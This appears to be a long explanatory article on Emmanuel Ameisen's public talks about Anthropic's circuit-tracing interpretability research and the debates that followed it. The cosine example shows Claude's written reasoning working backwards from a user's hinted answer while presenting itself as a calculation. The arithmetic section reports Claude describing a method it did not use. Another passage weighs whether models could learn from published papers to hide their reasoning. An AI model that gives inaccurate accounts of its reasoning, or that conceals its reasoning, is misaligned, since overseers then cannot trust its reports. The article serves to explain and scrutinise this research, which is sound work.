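# Emmanuel Ameisen's public talks and interviews on language model internals

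## Emmanuel Ameisen and the research he explains

Emmanuel Ameisen is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. He works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network when it produces an output. In March 2025, Anthropic published two long interpretability papers. Ameisen is the lead author of the methods paper, which introduces a technique called circuit tracing. The companion paper describes findings from applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. He has explained this work to engineers and general audiences on podcasts, in a video panel and in threads on X.

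Ameisen came to this research from applied machine learning. According to his O'Reilly biography, he led the AI programme at Insight Data Science, where he directed more than a hundred projects, and then worked as a staff engineer at Stripe. He also wrote an O'Reilly book, *Building Machine Learning Powered Applications*, on getting such systems into production. At Anthropic he started in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after it has learned from large amounts of text, and worked on making Claude better at programming and using tools.

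In *The Utility of Interpretability*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast for AI engineers, Ameisen said he changed teams because he had followed the field's papers for years and found them fascinating, and because he grew keener to know how the models worked as they improved. But the interpretability team's results came from tiny models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had extracted readable concepts from a single-layer language model. Ameisen remembers wondering whether this was "ever going to work on a real model". He says it did, though scaling it up took a lot of work.

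His main public explanations are these:

- **October 2022 and May 2024:** threads on X, where he posts as @mlpowered, about superposition in toy models and then about the concepts Anthropic had located inside Claude Sonnet.
- **Spring 2025:** the Latent Space episode, about an hour and a half of conversation with the papers on screen. The hosts held it back for a month, until open-source tools for drawing the graphs came out.
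- **August 2025:** an Anthropic panel video for a general audience, with his colleagues Josh Batson and Jack Lindsey.
- **Autumn 2025:** an interview for software developers.
- **July 2025 to late 2026:** more threads on X, and further interviews.

### Superposition and dictionary learning

A neural network is made of neurons, simple units that each output a number. Ameisen told Latent Space that in models that classify images, one can often look at a neuron and see what it detects, such as a curve or an edge. Most neurons in language models can't be interpreted this way. The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share neurons. Ameisen motivates the hypothesis by listing concepts a language model needs, such as the colours, the hours of the day, the cities of the world and the streets in each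 city. These soon outnumber both the model's neurons and the dimensions of its residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

Ameisen illustrates the packing with two neurons and five concepts. With one neuron's output on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, every state of the pair is a point on a plane. Each concept is a direction on that plane, and researchers call such a direction a feature. Directions at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a plane has room for only two of them. Five will fit if they fan out like the spokes of a wheel.

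This arrangement causes some interference between concepts. Neighbouring spokes lie 72 degrees apart (360 divided by 5). To read how strongly a concept is present, one projects the current state onto its spoke. If every spoke has length 1 and the model writes concept A at strength 1, each reading is the cosine of the angle between that spoke and A's. A reads as 1. Its two neighbours, B and E, each read as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 although neither is present, and the two far spokes, C and D, each read as cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Ignoring readings below 0.5 leaves only A.

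The same threshold fails when A and C are both present. Each now reads as 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while B, which sits between them and is absent, reads as 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the threshold picks out only B. This kind of packing therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few concepts are active at a time. It is reasonable to expect this of text, since a sentence about cooking involves almost none of the world's streets.

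In dictionary learning, researchers try to undo the packing by training a second model, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. In Ameisen's example, the autoencoder takes the two neuron outputs, expands them into five numbers and contracts those back into two. Training rewards it for reproducing the original pair while keeping most of the five numbers at zero. Nobody supplies labels at this stage. If training succeeds, each of the five numbers tracks one spoke, and a person can look at the passages where that number is high and give it a name such as "red". The researchers have to choose how many concepts to expand into, and Ameisen acknowledges that this choice is a guess.

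A name given in this way could be wrong, or the feature could be a by-product that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Golden Gate Claude was a public demonstration that at least one feature did play a part. Anthropic's researchers had found a direction in Claude that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and on photographs of it. They fixed it permanently at a high value and let people talk to the result. Asked for two plus two, Ameisen recalls, it would answer with four Golden Gate Bridges. Nobody had drawn up a shortlist: someone found the feature, colleagues thought the internal demo was hilarious, and it went out. (Another candidate in the same research was a feature for sycophantic praise, which made Claude gush over bad poems.)

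The team later decided that the label was slightly off. The feature stood for something closer to awe at the bridge's beauty, which is why the altered Claude kept talking about its orange paint. Turning a feature up can therefore show that a direction affects the output without showing exactly what it represents. It also doesn't explain how the model gets from one concept to the next. Ameisen compares a list of active features to a brain scan because it shows what was active while Claude answered but not the order of the steps, which circuit tracing is meant to show.

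### How circuit tracing works

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, predicts the next token. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons, processes the information at each position. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the residual stream.

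The MLPs are the part that superposition makes hard to read, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a readable substitute for them, the cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce a pattern of activity. A transcoder learns to reproduce a computation: given what went into the MLP, it predicts what came out. If *x* is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features at that layer are

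a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

where W_enc is a learned matrix and JumpReLU keeps any number above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of all earlier ones:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}.

"Cross-layer" means that a feature reads at one layer but can write to every later one, so a concept that persists through ten layers need not appear in the diagram as ten separate features. Training minimises the squared error of the estimate plus a penalty on active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

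The replacement model is the original model with all its MLPs replaced by the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well it mimics the original on a small 18-layer research model. The two agreed on the most likely next token in 50 per cent of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement would be higher on ordinary text. Still, the replacement model disagrees too often on these harder tokens to simply take the original's place.

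For each prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model with two corrections. First, at each layer and position, they measure the gap between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output and add it back as a constant, called an error node. Error nodes have effects but no inputs, so a graph can show that something unexplained contributed but not where it came from. Second, the researchers hold fixed which earlier tokens the original model attended to on that prompt and the scaling factors it used to normalise its activity. The corrected model's outputs match the original's exactly by construction, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may still reach the same output by different mechanisms.

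Freezing has a purpose beyond accuracy. With attention and normalisation held fixed, and transcoder features standing in for the MLPs, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, which makes it possible to say how much each source contributed to a target. The weight of the edge from source *s* to target *t* is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

the activation of the source times its linear effect on the target. Take a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a target feature that promotes the word "Austin". With invented numbers:

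| Source | Activation | Linear effect on target | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "capital" feature | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "University of Texas" feature | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Error node | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The target's input is the sum of the edges, 3.0. If its threshold is 1.5, it fires. The university feature has the strongest link to the target but is inactive on this prompt, so it contributes nothing and does not appear. Removing "Texas" lowers the input to 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the target does not fire.

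That last step is a prediction about the real model, and the researchers test predictions of this sort by intervention, pushing a feature up or down inside the original network and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. They report that the results generally agree in quality, with some deviations. (The Dallas prompt is a real case from the companion paper, and such a test backs it up.)

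A complete graph is too large to read, because about a hundred features are active at each token position and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained behaviour by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes remain, and people group the ones that seem to play the same role.

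What freezing attention costs is visible in the paper's own running example. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each to its own letter. "National" has almost no influence in it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word does its work by steering where the model attends, and the graph takes those attention patterns as given. (The team's later research went after this gap.)

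On Latent Space, Ameisen describes the same calculation in the other direction. He says one starts from a target feature, works backwards through the network to everything that fed into it, and multiplies by the activation of each source; a high value means strong influence. The backward pass yields *w* and the activation is *a*, so he hasn't simplified the calculation for the audience, and this is also how it runs in practice. He doesn't explain why the arithmetic is valid, mentioning only "a bunch of things" that make the graph linear. Those things are the frozen attention and the corrections just described, which introduce most of the method's approximations. Some minutes later, when a host asks about open problems, he acknowledges both weak points, saying that the field has no good way to take attention apart and that the dictionaries may never become perfect.

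### Cammarata's challenge

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, challenged the reason for building dictionaries at all, which he had helped to supply. He had worked with Chris Olah in 2019 on InceptionV1, an image model, and the two had found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. The circuit seemed to show the model spreading a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that they misread it. He says that nothing later in the network reads the car back out of that combination of neurons, so nothing was hidden there.

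Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins with one job and then takes on related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain the original letters. Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the mixture arbitrary. Cammarata blames the especially messy last layer of InceptionV1 on faults in its architecture. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular types. Superposition would lead one to expect the small versions to combine unrelated things, but they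 did not.

This is strong evidence about InceptionV1, but Ameisen had already said that neurons in vision models mostly make sense. His case rests on language models, where Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one thing.

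In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this with measurements. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error budget to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A circuit-tracing graph has only about a hundred active features per token, which makes a dictionary appealing even if every neuron has a clear label. The comparison overstates the dictionary's advantage, though, because a good part of the model's computation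 ends up in error nodes rather than features.

Other researchers were less enthusiastic about the essay than its first readers on social media. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of top models at under 0.01 per cent. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and it is central to superposition. A neuron can have one readable main job and still contribute weakly to storing many other things, which a count of main jobs would miss.

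If Cammarata is right, Ameisen's explanation of why language models are hard to read rests on a false premise, but circuit tracing is much less affected. Ameisen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that one could run the rest of their procedure on plain MLP neurons and still get useful results. The procedure calculates edges the same way whether a node is a learned feature or a neuron.

Ameisen does not appear to have answered Cammarata in public. The nearest thing to a response from Anthropic came from its fellows programme in November 2026, and it tends to support Cammarata's view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly catalogued what makes them fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For example,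 one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" to the output when it fires for either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John, so its triggers seem unrelated only if its output is ignored.

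## Spring 2025: the findings as told to engineers

In spring 2025, Ameisen discussed the March papers on two podcasts for technical listeners. TWIML AI's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen* (2025) came out on 14 April, and the Latent Space episode on 6 June. In both, he goes through cases from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. His argument on Latent Space rests mostly on five of these cases. In each, the researchers used an attribution graph to identify a possible step between prompt and answer, then altered that step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether the answer changed.

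### Hidden steps

The simplest prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin" in a single forward pass. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Ameisen argues that a model that had memorised the sentence would not need the Texas step. Claude might still have memorised the answer and represented Texas without using it, so the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

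Ameisen does not mention on the podcast that Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin ones. The swap shows that Claude uses the Texas step, but these connections bypass it and also contribute to the answer "Austin".

The medical case has more steps. The prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question is which one other symptom to ask about, though Ameisen remembers it as which test to run next. Claude's most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that does not appear in the prompt. In the graph, the patient's details activate preeclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing most, and the preeclampsia features activate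 features for other symptoms of the condition. Features for an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, are also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

### Concepts shared across languages

Ameisen also told Latent Space that Claude does not learn the concept of heat separately for English and French. The test prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, though he recalled the word as "hot". In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, while separate features track the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts.

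Lindsey and colleagues changed the operation, the word and the language separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt, although the new features had to be set to six times their natural strength. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, the model gave the opposite of hot, again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

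To see how general this was, they compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of features, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number active in both divided by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Ameisen suggests that such sharing may be part of why smarter models are smarter. A comparison of two models is thin support for that, and he offers it only as a possibility. He also acknowledges a tilt towards English, since the shared features connect more strongly to English output words.

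### Working backwards

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the second line began, though the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the newline made the second line end in "habit". In a poem about moonlight, injecting "green" turned a line about the peaceful night into "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

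Ameisen concludes that the model picks the rhyme before writing the line, and that this choice also shapes the words leading up to it, since a line about a peaceful night cannot sensibly end in "green". (The automatic transcript credits the second point to a host, but the passage completes Ameisen's sentence.) When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder failed to capture the others or because the model does not always plan.

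Ameisen asked to squeeze in the cosine problem at the end. A user asks for five times the cosine of 23,423 and says they worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude cannot compute that cosine directly, but its written reasoning looks like a calculation and gives the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows that Claude got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by.

The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.76, so 0.8 could pass for a rounded result. But when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. Claude reached the right answer whatever the hint on a problem it can do, involving the square root of 0.64. Ameisen says the model can "bamboozle" people and "lie", words that imply an intention to mislead. The experiment does not establish that intention, but it does show that a chain of thought can be an inaccurate account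 of how the model reached its answer. Ameisen recalls colleagues joking, when reasoning models became popular, that nobody needed interpretability any more because the model just tells you what it is doing.

### Parrots and heuristics

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". After the Dallas example, the host swyx said the result "pretty much disproves" this. Ameisen said, more mildly, that he does not find the phrase appropriate, because in the medical case Claude combines many representations in one pass rather than picking a word that tends to appear near "headache".

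He then raised the opposing view himself, saying that some people read the same paper and conclude that the model is a pile of heuristics mashed together, such as "if the blood pressure is high, then this". He left the question open, calling it a matter of "the eye of the beholder", and said people can now inspect the mechanism and decide whether they would trust it with medical questions.

The companion paper partly supports those readers. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude seems to apply many heuristics in parallel to medical prompts, some less clinically sound than others. Given a prompt about a man with signs of heart failure, Claude chose to ask about chest pain. That is an excellent question for distinguishing heart failure from a blocked coronary artery, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether Claude was weighing the two diagnoses.

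The two readings are compatible. A model that uses one heuristic to get from Dallas to Texas and another to get from Texas to Austin is still using a pile of heuristics, but it is also doing more than stitching together remembered phrases. The graphs provide less evidence about meaning, because someone who thinks words get their meaning from contact with the world outside text can accept the results of all these interventions and keep that view.

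Ameisen accepts that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, but says it does not follow that the model considers only that token. The poem changed his mind, since a model could have written good verse without representing how the line would end. He jokes that people who know no theory assume Claude plans because it writes their essays, while people who have studied the field for years insist that it can't. The team's research, which cost millions, found that the first group was right.

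### Why trust a label?

All of this depends on the "rabbit" feature actually representing rabbits. Vibhu Sapra, the guest host, asked how the team knows, and Ameisen agreed that it would be easy to fool oneself. He gave two kinds of evidence. The first comes from reading examples. In passage after passage, the feature labelled "say habit" is active just before the word "habit", and it raises the probability of the token "hab". The second comes from intervention. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature stops the model saying "rabbit", as it should if the label is right, and when the team suppressed "habit" as well, Claude produced "crabbit".

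The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper collects similar results in AI, including studies that found apparently readable features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Given these results, a tidy list of example passages cannot by itself establish that a network uses a concept. The paper recommends, as a minimum safeguard, running the same analysis on a randomised network.

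Interventions are better evidence, but the paper's criticism also applies to them. A large network often has several pathways that can each produce the same output on their own, so incompatible explanations can all pass a causal test. The paper's remedy is to ask richer questions about the network, usually through more targeted interventions.

Ameisen's best examples are less vulnerable to the first problem because their predictions are so specific. A random push might ruin a line of verse, but it is hard to see how it would produce a grammatical line about a meadow that ends in "green". The second problem remains, because a successful swap shows that a feature can drive the answer but not what else would have produced it, as the Dallas shortcut illustrates. The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. This exemption covers the graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues call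 hypotheses, but not the conclusions Ameisen draws after testing them.

In these interventions, the researchers hold the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes, such as the "Sacramento", "habit" and "green" results.

### Publishing the method

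Swyx asked whether the team had debated publishing at all, since the papers will end up in training data and future models might learn from them to hide their reasoning. Ameisen called it a trade-off between benefit and risk. He said Anthropic considers interpretability important and tractable and wants more people working on it. He thinks the number of people who take it seriously could make a real difference within two years. He said other Anthropic papers carry the same risk, including one that explains how a team built a model with hidden goals and how others caught it. So far the company has leaned towards publishing, though he said the question comes up over dinner. He did not estimate the risk, and the benefit he described depends on outsiders taking up the work.

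Engineers could trace circuits themselves from 29 May 2025, when Anthropic released open-source tools for it and Ameisen announced them in a thread on X. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of its fellows programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, a separate group, built the web interface. Users can generate a graph for their own prompt, label and share it, and test it by changing feature values. Anthropic had already tried the tools on the small open models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

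### Looking for the plan in open models

Later researchers have concentrated on the poem. In *What's the plan?* (2026), they steered an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma2 9B at the newline. After a first line ending in "brick", the model normally rhymed with "trick" or "stick". When they steered it from "-ick" sounds towards "-ore" sounds, it produced endings such as "defying winter's core". This supports the idea that the rhyme can be set at the newline, although they steered towards a sound, not a particular word.

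Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a later word and to choose earlier words that fit. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, while the smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the "accountant" features made the successful models worse at these cases. Multiplying those features by five corrected many failures, but boosting random features did not.

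That is planning one word ahead. On 985 rhyming couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but unlike Haiku, they seldom built the line towards it. The study, which lists Ameisen as an author, is the clearest follow-up to his favourite example, and it found little of the effect in another family of models.

In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found information about the coming rhyme at the newline. This information emerged as models got larger. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this type of evidence is too weak, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

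Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the steering experiment at every position in the prompt, on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering had worked only at the newline in Haiku, but in these models it worked right at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyming word, and steering at the newline didn't change the rhyme. When Jacopin steered at the newline and let the model write the whole line, the injected word usually came out as the first word of the line (703 of 720 samples) and the rhyme stayed the same.

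Jacopin's features came from much smaller transcoders, so they could have missed a plan. For a last test, Jacopin therefore set the features aside and copied the newline's entire internal state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. Jacopin also ran controls in the spirit of the dead salmon study. Random features also had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, though a far weaker one, so the importance of that position partly reflects the greater effect any intervention has there. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since the models are far smaller than Haiku. That seems fair, but the striking version of the claim still rests largely on one proprietary model.

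### The hundred-dollar bet

Sapra suggested that reinforcement learning might have caused the cosine trick, since it trains models to give people answers they like. Ameisen's intuition was that the trick came from pre-training, in which a model sees a great many maths problems, mostly with correct answers. If the answer is already in the text, working back from it is an easier way to predict the next token than computing a cosine. Similarly, anticipating the rhyme makes a poem easier to predict. He offered a hundred dollars to anyone who could show that either behaviour was present in a fine-tuned model but absent from the base model, the version before fine-tuning. Swyx pointed listeners to Qwen 3, which comes in both versions.

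Jacopin found no planning in base models, but that isn't enough to win the bet without a fine-tuned version that does plan. The main experiments by Hanna and Ameisen used fine-tuned models, which did so little backward planning in couplets that a base model could hardly do less. Neither study tests hint-following, the other half of the bet. A fair test is hard to run because base models may not attempt the task. Jacopin's never rhymed on bare prompts, and rhymed 78 per cent of the time only after seeing examples of verse.

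### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In the main Latent Space conversation, Ameisen is open about the method's gaps but doesn't mention the one-quarter estimate. An engineer who heard five clean examples could easily overestimate the success rate.

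Ameisen admits that attention and imperfect dictionaries are weak points, and the attention problem affects the examples he gives. In the French version of the "small" prompt, a crucial link between "opposite" and "large" runs through attention, which the graph cannot show. The cosine graph shows what Claude did with the hint but not why it attended to it.

His other reservation is about scale. Each graph explains one token on one prompt. He compares this to learning why a car stalled on a particular hill when you would rather know how an engine works. A reasoning model may write 6,000 tokens before it answers, and explaining each one would require 6,000 graphs, more than anyone will read.

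## August to November 2025: the Anthropic panel and an interview for developers

In August 2025, Anthropic released *Interpretability: Understanding how AI models think*, an hour-long video for people who had never read an interpretability paper. Stuart Ritchie, of the company's research communications team, asks Ameisen, Josh Batson and Jack Lindsey what people are talking to when they talk to Claude. He says it might be a glorified autocomplete, a search engine or something that thinks, but that nobody really knows.

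On 2 October, Ameisen spoke to software developers in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability* (2025), a 29-minute interview with Ben Lorica. On 20 November, Lorica's own podcast, the Data Exchange, released an episode with Ameisen called *How Language Models Actually Think*. It is unclear from the episode's page whether this was a new conversation or a repeat of the first.

### Organisms and microscopes

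On the panel, Lindsey, who came from neuroscience, describes the work as neuroscience on an artificial brain. Batson, a mathematician who used to work on computational microscopy, calls it biology on "organisms we've made out of math", according to *Decoding AI Minds*, a summary of the video. Ameisen talks more about what the team can do to a model, which he compares to putting an electrode in every neuron of a brain and adjusting each as precisely as one likes. Researchers can also repeat a test on thousands of identical copies of the model.

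The researchers compare their work to biology because nobody wrote the rules Claude follows. Training adjusted the model's parts until its predictions improved, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those parts do. Some of their findings are mundane, such as a feature that is active on bugs in code, or a way of numbering the characters in a story to keep track of them. Lindsey adds that natural selection shaped people to survive and reproduce, but people don't usually think of themselves in those terms. Similarly, training a model to predict the next word can give it intermediate goals and abstractions that are not about the next word. Ameisen told Lorica more plainly that models are "almost grown" and that researchers study them as they would a mouse, by switching parts off to see what stops working.

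A year later, Batson (2026) made the comparison more exact in *Interpretability: From Art Towards Science*. Physics can describe a neural network before training, when its parameters are random, but a trained network is more like an organism, full of quirks and accidents of history. Batson also says the field lacks a strong theory of how the data, the model and the training process produce these structures.

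Anthropic's researchers have complete access to Claude, yet they say on the panel that their microscope works about 20 per cent of the time. They can measure everything but have difficulty interpreting the measurements. This should temper the hope of Strad, a viewer who wrote up the panel for the Effective Altruism Forum. Strad reasons that if neuroscientists expect to understand the brain one day, researchers with far better access to language models should come to understand those too.

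### Six plus nine

Lindsey's main example on the panel is a feature that is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It responds to 6 + 9 and 36 + 59, and also to text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In Strad's retelling, one example is a question about when volume 6 of a publication from 1959 came out. The panel presents this as evidence that Claude has learned a general way to add rather than memorised each answer.

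The companion paper describes the rest of the circuit. Given 36 + 59, Claude makes two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum at somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate can be rough. If it narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer could only be 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a different one.

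The contrast with memorising is too strong, however, because Lindsey and colleagues call the 6 + 9 feature part of a lookup table, which is a set of memorised answers. The table is efficient because it only has to cover the 100 ways to pair two last digits, rather than the 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99, and Claude can use it everywhere. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", something between memorisation and generalisation. That fits the circuit better than the panel's description does, and makes it less surprising that, as Belinkov notes, models still make errors such as calling half a decade 2.5 years.

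### One finding at several levels

Anthropic presented the March research at several levels of detail. Viewers of the video could go on to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a short post without mathematics, then read the paper on findings and finally the paper on methods. Both papers are web pages with interactive diagrams, and the developer Simon Willison (2025) was delighted that neither was a PDF. The Latent Space hosts also admired the guided visualisations and discussed them with Ameisen at the end of their episode.

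The format suits attribution graphs, which are too large for a printed figure even after pruning. Readers can follow a simplified drawing that groups related features in one box. Unlike podcast listeners, they can also open the box to see the passages that activate each feature and judge whether the label is fair.

The team's explanation of hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, changes a lot between levels. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. Claude answered "basketball" for Jordan and said it could find no record of Batkin. In the graphs, features that amount to "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Jordan's name, unlike Batkin's, activates features for familiar people and things, which suppress the "can't answer" features.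 When the researchers forced the familiarity features on for Batkin, Claude said he played chess.

They also traced a hallucination that nobody had forced. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although Claude did not produce a correct title. Familiarity with a name and knowledge of a particular fact are separate, so there are four possible combinations:

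| | Claude can recall the fact | Claude cannot recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Name seems familiar** | Correct answer (Jordan) | Invented answer (Karpathy) |
| **Name seems unfamiliar** | Needless refusal | Justified refusal (Batkin) |

The panel describes two systems, one that produces answers and one that judges whether Claude knows the answer, which don't always communicate. This account is easy to follow, but it omits that the circuit defaults to refusal, which must be suppressed before Claude answers. A viewer could instead picture a checker that reviews a finished answer. The example in *Decoding AI Minds*, in which Claude names London as the capital of France, adds to the confusion because any model knows France's capital well, whereas the circuit explains errors about things that are familiar but poorly known.

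The panel explains why the problem arises. Early training rewards a model for giving its best guess at whatever comes next, and the model learns to decline to answer later, when developers turn it into an assistant. The speakers add that making the judgement stricter makes the model more cautious and may make it do worse on easy questions.

In his version for Lorica, Ameisen restores the default refusal and the two Michaels. He replaces features with "neurons", which saves him from explaining dictionary learning but suggests that Claude has a single unit for fame. He corrects this later in the interview, saying that it is usually groups of neurons that mean something. In O'Reilly's transcript, he also talks of seeing which of Claude's "weight matrices light up", a less helpful shortcut that he does not correct. A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so they are the same whether Claude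 is asked about Jordan or Batkin. The activity that passes through them differs, and a developer who wanted to repeat the experiment would have to record that activity.

He is also clearer than the panel about the finding's limits. Lorica said he would prefer a model that was right 60 per cent of the time, if he knew which 60 per cent, to one that was right 95 per cent of the time but gave no warning of its errors. The circuit doesn't provide that warning. Ameisen said the team can see that Claude treats a person as known, but can't yet tell whether what it then says is fact or invention. He compared this to forgetting an actor's name. A person admits they can't remember it, but a model sometimes keeps talking.

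### Lying, bullshitting and thinking

Ameisen told Lorica that when a calculation is too hard, a model's written reasoning "could be lying to you". The companion paper uses two more careful terms. "Bullshitting", borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, means that Claude makes up an answer without regard for whether it is true. "Motivated reasoning" means that Claude works backwards from a user's hint, as it did with the cosine. On Frankfurt's account, a liar knows the truth and hides it. Claude had no value for the cosine to hide, so "lying" does not fit. Lindsey's phrase on the panel, "bullshitting you with an ulterior motive", combines the paper's two categories but is closer to the evidence.

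The blunter word is useful as a warning to developers that they shouldn't treat written reasoning as a log of what the model did. But Ameisen applied the warning to reasoning models just after telling Lorica that his team had not studied in depth how those models differ from others. The experiments were on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model.

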